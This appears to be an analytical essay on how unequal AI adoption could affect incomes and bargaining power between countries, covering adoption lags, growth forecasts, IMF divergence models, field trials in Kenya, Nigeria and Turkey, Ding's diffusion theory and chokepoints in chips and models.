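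Cybersecurity is a special case because a developer's safeguards can block some of what a model can do. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which remain on in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap between the models may therefore be smaller for ordinary users than these results suggest.

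Even a short lag can mean a noticeably weaker model. According to Epoch AI, the average gap between the best open and closed models in early 2026 was as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Progress has also sped up. The best score on Epoch AI's index grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before, so a four-month lag now covers nearly twice as much progress as it did in 2023.

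For many people in poor countries, high prices add more to the lag than the wait for an open model does. The rate at which AI prices have fallen suggests that Pakistanis would have to wait 1.6 to 2.6 years for a given level of performance to cost them the same share of their income as it costs Americans today. Open models trail closed ones by three to eight months, so someone who waits for an open model and then for its price to fall faces a total lag of roughly two to three years. A Pakistani bank or university that can pay American prices has to wait only until the developer gives it access.

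We should not put the two-year usage lag between the Global North and the Global South into the formula, even though it falls in this range. It already reflects low use as well as late arrival, so adding an intensity gap would count some of the shortfall twice.

### How much AI could raise growth

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by more than a hundredfold. Daron Acemoglu made one of the lowest in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI could affect about 20 percent of the work in the American economy, that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of that work within ten years, and that it would cut costs by about 14 percent where they used it. Multiplying the three gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu lowered the figure to 0.53 percent because some tasks are harder for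 AI to learn.

On these figures, a lag in adopting AI hardly matters. Even a country with no AI would be only about 1 percent poorer after ten years than if it had adopted AI fully.

But the result depends on the inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method in 2024 with different readings of the evidence and got gains of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. Acemoglu took his estimates of cost savings from experiments with early chatbots, before AI agents could rewrite whole programs. He also left out the possibility that AI speeds up science. His estimate now looks too low, although firms have changed what they produce more slowly than AI has improved. If frontier growth rose from 2 to 2.7 percent a year, a three-year lag would make the leader about 8 percent richer than the follower, instead of 6 percent.

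The case for much faster growth rests on AI's ability to replace workers. An economy that doubles its workers and machines can roughly double its output, and can more than double it if some of the extra workers do research and find better methods. In modern economies, extra output does not lead to more workers, because richer people do not have more children. But if AI can do people's jobs, an economy can spend its extra output on chips and data centres that supply more labour, which produces still more output.

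*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews this argument and nine objections to it, including regulation and shortages of physical inputs. It considers whether AI could make the world economy grow by around 30 percent a year, about ten times as fast as today. It concludes that such growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour across most of the economy, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. Epoch AI built the same feedback into its 2025 model, GATE, in which investment in computing power and better software automates more tasks, and the resulting output pays for more investment. Users can change the assumptions, including the cost of investing quickly, and growth in the model can rise far above any historical rate.

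The main objection is that the tasks AI cannot do will limit the gains from the tasks it can. If AI did 80 percent of all work for free and the economy still needed the other 20 percent in fixed proportion, output could rise at most fivefold. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti used past automation in the United States to estimate how much such "weak links" limit growth. In their model, growth accelerates so slowly that output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19 percent higher in 2060.

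Output could still grow very fast for a period despite bottlenecks. A fivefold rise in output would add about 3.3 percent a year if spread over 50 years, but about 17 percent a year if it took ten. The speed of automation therefore matters as well as its extent, and a country that lags loses the most output while automation is under way.

The evidence so far does not settle which growth forecast is right. Capabilities have improved faster than Acemoglu's method allows for, which makes the lowest forecasts less convincing. But bottlenecks can be strong. In software, AI agents have increased the number of releases far less than the amount of code. Growth of a few percent a year therefore seems likelier in the near term than growth of 30 percent. If so, a country that lagged two or three years in AI would lose a few percent of its income, much less than it would lose by using AI half as intensively.

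### Whether followers can catch up faster

Copying is usually cheaper than inventing, since a follower can skip failed experiments and buy equipment after its price has fallen. In Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin's 1997 model, copying is cheapest for the countries furthest behind, because they have the most uncopied inventions to choose from. Comin and Mestieri mention this as one possible reason for the length of adoption lags. If it applies to AI, faster progress at the frontier would give followers more to copy, and their lags might shrink.

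AI developers do seem able to stay within a few months of the leader while using much less computation. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and it scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Epoch's estimates imply that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much computation to train it, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Some of the reduction must also come from better methods that OpenAI could use too.

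Followers have not caught up. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The major open models that Raschka lists since 2024 came out between 64 and 175 days behind, with no clear downward trend. Cheap copying has kept the lag short even as the frontier has sped up, but the same lag leaves followers further behind as growth rises.

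Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps described this race in a simple model in 1966. They assumed that a follower grows faster the further behind it is:

follower's growth rate = φ × (leader's level / follower's level − 1)

Here φ measures how quickly the follower absorbs what the leader already knows. Nelson and Phelps argued that φ depends on education. When the leader's level is 1 + g/φ times the follower's, both grow at the leader's rate, g, and the proportional gap between them stays constant.

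If φ is one-third, the leader is 6 percent ahead at 2 percent growth, the same as with a fixed three-year lag. Its lead is 30 percent at 10 percent growth and 90 percent at 30 percent growth, compared with 35 and 146 percent under the fixed lag. As growth rises from 2 to 30 percent, followers' lag falls from 2.9 years to 2.1 because they have more to copy, but the gap between them and the leader still widens.

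To keep the leader's advantage at 6 percent while frontier growth rose from 2 to 30 percent, φ would have to rise fifteenfold. Developers who copy models might catch up that quickly, since they already work on a timescale of months. The firms, schools and public offices that have to put the models to use seem less likely to, unless AI can do most of the teaching and reorganising.

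## How incomes could diverge even if AI use evened out

If the lags disappeared and people and firms in Nigeria used AI as much as those in the United States do, incomes could still diverge, because a country can use a technology without owning any of it, and the same tool saves more money where wages are high. Economists have described four ways this could happen: profits could flow to the owners of models and chips, investment could move to countries where automation pays best, countries whose exports rely on cheap labour could lose their advantage, and AI might suit more of the jobs in rich countries. There is also a serious argument that poor countries would gain more, because they are short of the expertise that AI supplies.

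### Profits for the owners of models and chips

A firm that uses AI shares the benefit with its suppliers. If a chatbot saves a shop in Lagos $100 a month and costs $20, the shop keeps $80, and the other $20 goes to the developer, the data centre and the chip maker. If the developer charged $90, the shop would keep only $10. Statistics on AI use would be the same in both cases.

The price a developer can charge depends on competition. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that AI tends to create natural monopolies, in which a few "superstar" firms in a few powerful countries serve the whole world. Training a model is expensive, but serving one more customer costs little, which favours the largest suppliers. Korinek and Stiglitz propose global tax rules that would let countries tax transactions within their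 borders, wherever the seller is based.

Competition seems to have left users with much of the gain so far. Prices are falling fast and open-weight models are close behind the frontier, so a firm that can accept last year's performance has many suppliers to choose from. Large profits are more likely on chips and the newest models, so profits matter most for divergence between countries if frontier models become far more valuable than slightly older ones.

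Countries can also buy a share of the profits. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, for example, has set up an AI company with a $10 billion venture fund. Low-income countries have much less to invest.

### Investment where wages are high

*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) presents a model, built for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), in which rich and poor economies get the same technology at the same time. The paper uses "robots" to mean any machine or software that can replace workers, including AI. In the model, the rich economy's higher overall productivity makes it 15 times as rich per person, roughly the ratio between the United States and low-income countries.

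Robots cost the same everywhere but wages do not, so firms in the rich economy have more reason to use robots:

robots per worker (rich) / robots per worker (poor) = (wage (rich) / wage (poor))^σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms replace workers with robots when wages rise relative to the cost of robots. If σ is 1, both economies spend the same share of income on robots. If σ is 3, an economy with ten times the wages uses 1,000 times as many robots per worker.

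Alonso and colleagues then make robots twice as productive in both economies. An economy gains more if robots already do more of its work. In the table, robots' initial share of income in the rich economy is 4 percent. Alonso and colleagues report the 39 percent gain and the equal gains at an elasticity of 1, and the other results follow from their equations.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Robots' share of income, poor economy (%) | Long-run rise in output, rich economy (%) | Long-run rise in output, poor economy (%) |
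|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 15 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 39 | 0.1 |

With an elasticity of 3, the rich economy goes from 15 to about 21 times as rich as the poor one, while with an elasticity of 1 the ratio does not change. If robots can replace only unskilled workers, the rich economy gains 23 percent instead of 39 percent at an elasticity of 3, and the gap widens less.

The evidence on the elasticity is limited. Across 43 countries in 2010, manufacturers in countries with 1 percent higher wages used about 1.65 percent more industrial robots per worker. Alonso and colleagues say this and similar data suggest an elasticity between 1.5 and 3, but acknowledge they have not estimated it rigorously. Countries with high wages also have better infrastructure and more engineers, which could also explain why they use more robots, and the elasticity may be different for software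 than for factory robots.

In this model, firms in both economies have equal access to AI, but those in the poor economy choose to automate less, so use is unequal. That difference might not show up in the share of people who use AI.

The poor economy's disadvantage is also partly a delay. Its wages are about a fourteenth of the rich economy's, so by the same equations, once robots became about 14 times as productive, it would rely on them as much as the rich economy does at the start.

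Capital flows make the adjustment harder for the poor economy. When robots improve, investment earns more in the rich economy, so savers in the poor one lend abroad instead of investing at home. With an elasticity of 3, the poor economy's output falls for a time, and wages there take longer to recover than in the rich economy. The savers eventually earn enough interest from abroad for the poor economy to consume more than it produces. If its government blocks capital flows, the poor economy avoids most of the slump but loses almost all of the long-run gain in consumption.

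Investment in AI is concentrated in rich countries. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, reports that private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, which came second. But these figures do not show that the money came from poor countries. The foreign commitments the paper mentions, such as an Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States across several sectors, come from rich economies.

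A larger IMF model, in *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), produces the opposite flow. It assumes that AI raises productivity more in services that countries rarely trade, such as health care and education, than in most traded goods. These services become cheaper in the United States, the dollar falls in real terms, and American exports rise. The US current account improves, so the country's net borrowing from the rest of the world falls even though it invests more. Whether AI pulls capital out of poor countries therefore depends on which industries it improves most.

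### Exports built on cheap labour

Many countries have grown by selling the work of people who earn less than Americans or Europeans, first in factories and later in call centres and software firms. Suppose a support call costs $10 to handle in Ohio and $3 in Manila. If AI can handle it for 50 cents anywhere, the American client has little reason to send it to Manila, even if Philippine firms use AI just as much as American ones.

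Alonso and colleagues model this with two traded goods. The poor economy makes only the one that needs more unskilled labour. When better robots replace unskilled workers, that good becomes cheaper, so the poor economy earns less for its exports. If robots replace workers easily enough, the poor economy's output falls permanently, whereas in their one-good model it always rises in the long run.

Alonso and colleagues point out in a footnote that the result would reverse if robots replaced skilled workers instead. The poor economy's exports would then become more valuable relative to its imports. When they published the model in 2020, most economists expected automation to affect unskilled work more. Today's AI writes software and drafts contracts, so the footnote's case may fit it better than the main model. A garment exporter such as Bangladesh could then benefit from cheaper foreign expertise,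 while India, which exports software services, could lose.

Korinek and Stiglitz add exporters of raw materials to the list of possible losers. In their model, the world combines skilled labour, L, with natural resources, N, to produce output Y:

Y = L^γ × N^(1 − γ)

Resource exporters receive the share 1 − γ of world output. If better technology reduced that share from 10 to 8 percent, their income would fall by a fifth if world output stayed the same, and world output would have to grow by a quarter to make up the loss. But AI also increases demand for some materials. The Council of Economic Advisers cites an estimate that data centres could need more than 10 percent of today's gallium supply by 2030.

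Korinek and Stiglitz argue more broadly that better technology makes it possible for everyone to gain but does not guarantee it. Whether workers gain depends on whether firms want more or fewer of them at the old wage. If they want fewer, wages fall, at least until investment catches up. A government can tax the winners and compensate the losers within its own country, but no institution exists to do this on a large scale across borders.

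These losses are not inevitable. Korinek and Stiglitz think China may be among the winners because it no longer depends so heavily on cheap labour. They also argue that governments could encourage technology that creates work, and that developing countries could adapt foreign inventions to use more labour. Large transfers between countries would also offset the losses, but Korinek and Stiglitz consider them politically unlikely.

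A study of customer support shows how the same technology can help outsourced workers and threaten their jobs. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 14 percent more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled agents resolved 34 percent more, while the most skilled gained little.

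At that rate, 88 agents can do the work of 100. Keeping all 100 employed would require clients to buy at least 14 percent more support. The Council of Economic Advisers is fairly optimistic about such cases in general, citing the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency increases total use of a resource. For employment to grow, savings must lead to lower prices, and demand must rise faster than the labour needed for each unit falls. That may happen in software, where many firms have projects they cannot yet afford, but it seems less likely for support calls about broken routers.

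Entrepreneur India's *AI and the Global Economy* reports that the World Trade Organization (WTO) projects AI will raise world output by 12 to 13 percent by 2040. The WTO also expects service workers, particularly in developing countries, to face the greatest disruption.

### Jobs that AI can assist or replace

AI can do more for an accountant than for someone who weeds a field by hand. Cerutti and colleagues report that about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, compared with 42 percent in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income countries. Exposure means AI's abilities overlap with those the job requires, so it includes both jobs AI could assist and jobs it could replace.

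Cerutti and colleagues calculate each region's productivity gain by scaling the American one:

productivity gain = US gain × (exposure × preparedness, relative to the United States) × access

Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, on which the United States scores 0.77 and low-income countries 0.35. Access is 1 if a region can get the chips, data and other technology it needs. Cerutti and colleagues assume that AI raises American productivity by 1.5 percent over ten years in a low scenario and 4.3 percent in a high one. They use a model of the world economy to calculate the effects on output.

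| Region | Rise in output after ten years, low scenario (%) | Rise in output after ten years, high scenario (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Other advanced economies | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| European Union and Switzerland | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| China | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Emerging markets in Asia and elsewhere | 1.0 | 3.0 |
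| Low-income countries | 0.9 | 2.7 |

In Cerutti and colleagues' estimates, the United States gains twice as much as low-income countries, but the ratio between the two incomes rises by only 2.6 percent over the decade in the high scenario. In Alonso and colleagues' model with an elasticity of 3, it rises by 39 percent. Most of the difference comes from how much AI is assumed to raise productivity, which Cerutti and colleagues take from earlier studies. The productivity gain in their high scenario is about as large as the contribution of information technology to American productivity between 1995 and 2006.

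Better policy closes only part of the gap. If emerging markets and low-income countries became as well prepared as the best country in their own group, they would still gain less than the United States. If export controls or other restrictions halved AI access for all of these countries except China, their output gains would fall by about one percentage point, and the United States would gain more than three times as much as low-income countries.

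We can use the formula to isolate the effect of the kinds of jobs people do. Suppose every country had equal preparedness and access, so that AI use evened out wherever AI was useful. With 26 percent of jobs highly exposed instead of 60, low-income countries would still get only 43 percent of the American productivity gain.

That calculation assumes that each exposed job yields the same benefit everywhere. If AI helped an inexperienced nurse in a rural clinic much more than a specialist in Boston, the gap would be smaller and could even reverse. The formula also leaves out people who benefit from AI without using it at work, such as a farmer who gets a better crop forecast. The model mostly excludes the flow of profits to AI developers, which could widen the gap, because it has no foreign ownership and assumes that suppliers charge only small markups on AI-intensive imports.

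*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (Gambacorta and colleagues, 2025) is a Bank for International Settlements study of 56 economies. It combines American data on each industry's exposure to AI with the same IMF preparedness index. According to SUERF's summary, *Who benefits from generative AI*, AI could slow income convergence. This does not strongly confirm Cerutti and colleagues' results, because both studies assume that better-prepared countries gain more.

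### Expertise where it is scarce

A medical chatbot gives a second opinion to someone with a good doctor nearby, but it may be the only opinion available to someone who lives a day's journey from the nearest doctor. The same reasoning applies to teachers, lawyers and farm advisers. If AI also helps inexperienced workers most, as it did in customer support, countries with few experts should gain more from it than countries with many.

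The best medical evidence comes from Kenya. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Robert Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health. Some clinicians had an AI tool that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who rated a sample of visits found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. But their patients did not report clearly better recoveries. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, was a partner in the study. The clinics also already kept electronic records, which many clinics in poor countries lack.

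Tutoring has also produced large effects. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), a World Bank study by Martín De Simone and colleagues, describes a randomised trial among first-year senior secondary students in Nigeria. For six weeks, students used Microsoft Copilot to practise English in after-school sessions with a teacher present. Relative to students not offered the sessions, their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, and their scores on a wider test that included digital skills rose by 0.31.

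De Simone and colleagues equate the gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, a figure that partly reflects how little students normally learn in a year. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from AI rather than extra time with a teacher. Students who were doing better at the start also gained more.

The design of an AI tutor can matter more than whether students have one. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested two versions of a GPT-4 tutor with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. One version, an ordinary chatbot, raised scores on practice problems by 48 percent, but when students later took an exam without it, they scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had it. The other version gave hints instead of answers, which raised practice scores by 127 percent and largely avoided the drop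 in exam scores.

AI business advice has been less successful. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Nicholas Otis and colleagues randomly gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs access to a GPT-4 business adviser over WhatsApp. They found no clear average effect on revenue and profit. Entrepreneurs who had been doing well improved their results by just over 15 percent, while those who had been doing badly did about 8 percent worse than similar entrepreneurs without the adviser.

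The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the difference seems to lie in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. A support agent can copy a good reply to a familiar complaint, but a shopkeeper who is told to cut prices, advertise or stock something new has to judge which suggestion suits the shop. AI may therefore help less skilled people most when it provides a usable answer, and skilled people most when they have to choose among several plausible ones.

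These trials used GPT-4 or models from around the same time, and newer models might give struggling shopkeepers better advice. Still, the trials show that access alone does not ensure that weaker firms benefit. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) recommend that governments monitor whether AI mainly helps skilled workers and capable firms or makes technology cheaper to adopt more broadly. They worry most about economies below a threshold of human capital, and suggest using AI there to reduce the cost of learning, not just widening access.

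The experiments measure errors, test scores and profits over weeks or months, not national income. Better schooling takes decades to raise an economy's output, and better medical care may improve lives without raising measured income much. So the case for convergence is stronger in health and education than in income, at least in the near term.

### Two accounts of a second "Great Divergence"

Historians use the term "Great Divergence" for the period when industrialising countries pulled ahead of the rest of the world. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and the Council of Economic Advisers both ask whether AI could cause another divergence. UNDP wants to keep poor countries from falling behind, while the council wants the United States to stay ahead.

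UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, nearly 70 percent of them in developing countries. In some rich economies, two-thirds of people use AI, compared with about 5 percent in many low-income countries. UNDP argues that many countries adopt AI slowly but are already exposed to the disruption it causes. This fits the trade channel, since a call centre can lose its foreign clients to AI before people in its own country start using it. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) also warns of wider gaps in people's capabilities and in systems of government.

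UNDP somewhat oversimplifies the history. It describes "almost no income gap" between regions in 1800, but by Maddison's estimates, Western incomes were nearly twice those elsewhere by 1820. Philip Schellekens, UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, said that AI was "heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries" after 50 years of convergence, according to Arise News' *UN report warns AI may widen gap between developed and developing countries*. But poor countries have grown clearly faster than rich ones only since the mid-1990s. Schellekens (2025) is more cautious in a set of slides, *The Next Great Divergence*, which recalls Thomas Edison's failed prediction that films would replace books.

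The Council of Economic Advisers mostly compares the United States with China and Europe. It finds that the United States leads on most measures of investment, performance and adoption, and presents deregulation, energy production and technology exports as ways to extend that lead. It discusses poor countries only briefly, noting that low-income economies accounted for less than 1 percent of global AI use in 2024 and suggesting that developing countries might skip some infrastructure by using AI mainly on smartphones.

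The council lists estimates of AI's effect on output that range from about 1 percent to more than 45 percent. It argues that the lowest few seem too low, because AI investment added to American output at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. But those estimates concern gains from using AI, whereas spending on data centres counts towards output even if the centres never make anyone more productive.

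It also cites a range of 4.7 to 19.5 percent for US gains, from a 2022 version of Alonso and colleagues' study. The lower figure matches the case in their 2020 model where the elasticity is 1 and poor economies gain just as much. In that model, larger US gains come with a wider gap between countries. The council and UNDP could therefore both be right about AI's effects and still disagree about whether to welcome them.

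### Gaps within countries

A country can pull ahead of others while many of its own people fall behind. In Alonso and colleagues' model, the rich economy gains more from robots than the poor one, but the share of its income that goes to workers also falls further. If robots easily replace unskilled workers but not skilled ones, unskilled wages fall in both economies, and by more in the rich one. Similarly, an American support agent who loses a job to AI could be worse off even if the United States gains more than other countries.

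Average incomes could also converge between countries while inequality grew within them. If AI made India's best programmers and largest companies far more productive, India's average income could catch up with that of the United States while most Indians gained little. In the Kenyan business trial, AI widened the gap in results between entrepreneurs without clearly changing the average. A similar pattern across a whole economy would barely affect the gap in average income between countries.

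The two kinds of gap also need different remedies. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, find that redistribution can ease the pressures AI creates, though it reduces efficiency by an amount that depends on a country's finances and the age of its population. But a government can redistribute only the profits it can tax. If most AI profits arise in California, the United States can use them to compensate its workers, but the Philippines cannot.

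## How unequal diffusion affects bargaining power between states

Uneven diffusion of AI could change states' power over one another as well as their wealth. A country that uses AI widely may grow faster and so afford a larger military, more aid and more research. A country that controls the chips or models others need can demand something in return for access. A country can have one of these kinds of power without the other. In early 2026, for example, people in the United Arab Emirates were more than twice as likely to use AI as people in the United States, but the Emirates relied on American chips.

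### Broad use and the rise of great powers

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country overtakes its rivals when it spreads a general-purpose technology through its economy faster than they do. He rejects the common view that countries rise by dominating a few new industries, or "leading sectors". In his account, the gains come slowly, often over decades, as ordinary firms in many industries become more productive.

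*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, discusses his main cases. During the First Industrial Revolution, Britain had many mechanical and civil engineers with links to scientists and entrepreneurs, so machines spread through many industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the most celebrated chemical industry, but the United States pulled ahead because its manufacturers adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts across the economy. In the 1980s, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, but computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy and contributed to its productivity boom in the 1990s.

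Japan is the most useful case because the two theories predict different outcomes for it. If dominating new industries were enough, Japan would have overtaken the United States.

Ding attributes much of the difference between countries to "skill infrastructure", the education and training that give large numbers of people the engineering skills a technology needs. Britain had mechanics' institutes that held evening lectures, and the United States had computer science degrees. In an interview with the bank UBS, Ding describes the AI equivalent of these skilled workers as developers who can further train an open model on an industry's data and show how a company could use it. He focuses on how many such developers a country has rather than how good its best ones are.

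If Ding is right, a country gains little by keeping an invention to itself. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of Ding's book for the IMF's magazine, concludes that no single country can monopolise a technology like AI. But Ding limits his argument to economic growth. He told the US Senate in 2023 that leadership in invention may matter more for military power and for control over supply chains.

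### Objections to the theory

Daniel Drezner objects that people can identify a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, and that few politicians will plan for shifts in power that take decades. Ding replies that researchers can spot likely candidates early, for example by counting how many fields have patents that mention a technology. AI would presumably do well on such a test, so Drezner's objection about the long delay is the more serious one for AI.

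Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask which institutions spread a technology well, and want an answer that does not depend on knowing whether the technology spread. Ding concedes that he does not specify these institutions. This risks circular reasoning, because if a training system counts as effective whenever the technology spread, no case can contradict the theory. Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI is different because it replaces workers. If AI agents can do the engineering that adoption requires, a country will need fewer engineers and more computing power.

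David Kang offers a simpler explanation, that Japan failed to catch up because it had too few people. Ding answers that in the early 1990s Japan's income per person reached about 85 percent of the American level and its total output 71 percent. These figures are inconsistent, because with about half as many people as the United States and 85 percent of its income per person, Japan would have had only a little over 40 percent of American output. The two figures must be based on different conversions of yen into dollars, and the 71 percent figure probably reflects the strong yen.

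Kang's objection has some force. To match American output, Japan would have needed about twice the American income per person, however well it used computers. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it would need only about a quarter of American income per person. Ding replies that population is a poor measure of power, since a large population also requires spending on welfare and internal security, and that China's total output is still only about 65 percent of America's.

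### Skill infrastructure in the United States and China

*National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023) compares the two countries by counting the universities that employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. It also divides the indicators in WIPO's 2020 Global Innovation Index into measures of invention and measures of the ability to spread technology, and averages each country's world rankings.

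| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Universities that met the standard, 2020–21 | 159 | 29 |
| Average world rank, invention | 11.9 | 13.8 |
| Average world rank, diffusion | 26.9 | 47.2 |
| Firms that used cloud computing, 2018 | Over 85% | Less than half the US rate |

China almost matches the United States in invention but lags far behind it in diffusion. Ding calls this China's "diffusion deficit" and compares it to that of the Soviet Union, whose scientific achievements led foreign observers to overrate its technology.

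The university count is a strange way to measure a broad base of skills, though, because it depends on research papers, and a college could train thousands of competent engineers without publishing any. Sharma's *How China’s Education System is Driving AI Diffusion* describes more than 2,300 undergraduate AI programmes that Chinese universities have opened, most of them focused on industrial uses. Students learn to connect factory databases and prepare data, but only basic machine learning, so the programmes don't need top AI researchers. Ding's count would miss many of them. But we don't know how good the programmes are, or whether their graduates find jobs that use these skills.

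The figures also predate ChatGPT. Ding told the Senate in 2023 that Chinese language models trailed by years, and they now trail by months. In the June 2026 UBS interview, he still expected the United States to lead in diffusion. He argued that Chinese companies have fewer digital records, use less cloud computing and are less willing to pay for language models. He worried most that American restrictions on foreign students and cuts to higher education could reduce the country's supply of engineers.

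Revenue figures fit his point about demand. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. But Chinese models are cheaper and often free to download, so revenue understates how much people use them.

Chinese policy is closer to Ding's advice than American policy is. Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese officials see AI mainly as a way to improve a wide range of industries, and that they are not aiming for human-level general AI. DW reports that China's "AI Plus" initiative is meant to put AI into industry, services, health care and government. On balance, the United States seems to start from a stronger position, but the evidence for this is older and weaker than Ding's confidence suggests.

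### Chokepoints

A country can also gain power from its position in a network that other countries depend on. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that global networks tend to grow unequally, with a few hubs that have far more connections than the rest. A state with authority over a hub can gather information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

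Their first example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist financing, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. The internet shows that a state needs both legal authority over a hub and domestic institutions that allow it to act. American agencies could collect data from American internet companies, but US law and political norms made it hard to order those companies to cut other countries off.

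The two effects depend on how AI is supplied. A developer that hosts a model can record what foreign users ask and close their accounts. A country that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers avoids both risks. Chips fall in between, since a government can stop the next shipment but usually can't switch off chips that have already arrived. The US government showed that it has the authority and willingness to use a model as a chokepoint in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two new models.

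### Where the chips, data centres and models are

People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China control most of the infrastructure (GZERO Media, *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*, 2026). Epoch AI traced AI chips using customs records and estimates of domestic production, and found that 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including Chinese-made chips. The American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the study (何, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, 2026). China had about 18 percent of the chips, but many were weaker models.

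Smuggled chips may not appear in customs records. Epoch AI separately estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Chinese production is far too small to fill the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

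Ownership of AI computing power is even more concentrated than its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a data centre's location doesn't determine who benefits from it, because customers can rent capacity from abroad. For example, US export controls generally permit Chinese companies to use foreign cloud services.

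AI needs more than computing power. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares China with what it calls the G7+, broadly the large rich democracies and their partners.

| Layer | Who leads |
|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | China, by a wide margin |
| Energy | China |
| Semiconductors | G7+, by a wide margin |
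| Cloud infrastructure | G7+, by a wide margin |
| AI models | Roughly level |
| Connectivity | G7+, slightly |
| Connected devices | China, by a wide margin |
| Applications and services | G7+, by a wide margin |

"Roughly level" overstates China's position on models, since its best ones still trail by some months. But China leads in several layers that are hard to replace quickly. The G7+ also isn't a single actor. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms supply most of the specialised memory.

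A government's influence over a layer of the AI supply chain depends partly on whether it hosts a company's headquarters or its factories. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland are active in nine of them, but only one of those nine takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four elements, including chip assembly and testing, while Vietnamese firms are active in one. Liu and Turobov caution that hosting headquarters or operations doesn't prove that a government has control.

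### A bargaining example

How much a supplier can demand depends on the buyer's outside option, which is what the buyer can get without a deal. Suppose access to a frontier model is worth 100 a year to a country, and the best open-weight substitute is worth 60. The country will give up at most 40 for access, because beyond that it does better with the substitute. If a new open-weight model is worth 85, that maximum falls to 15.

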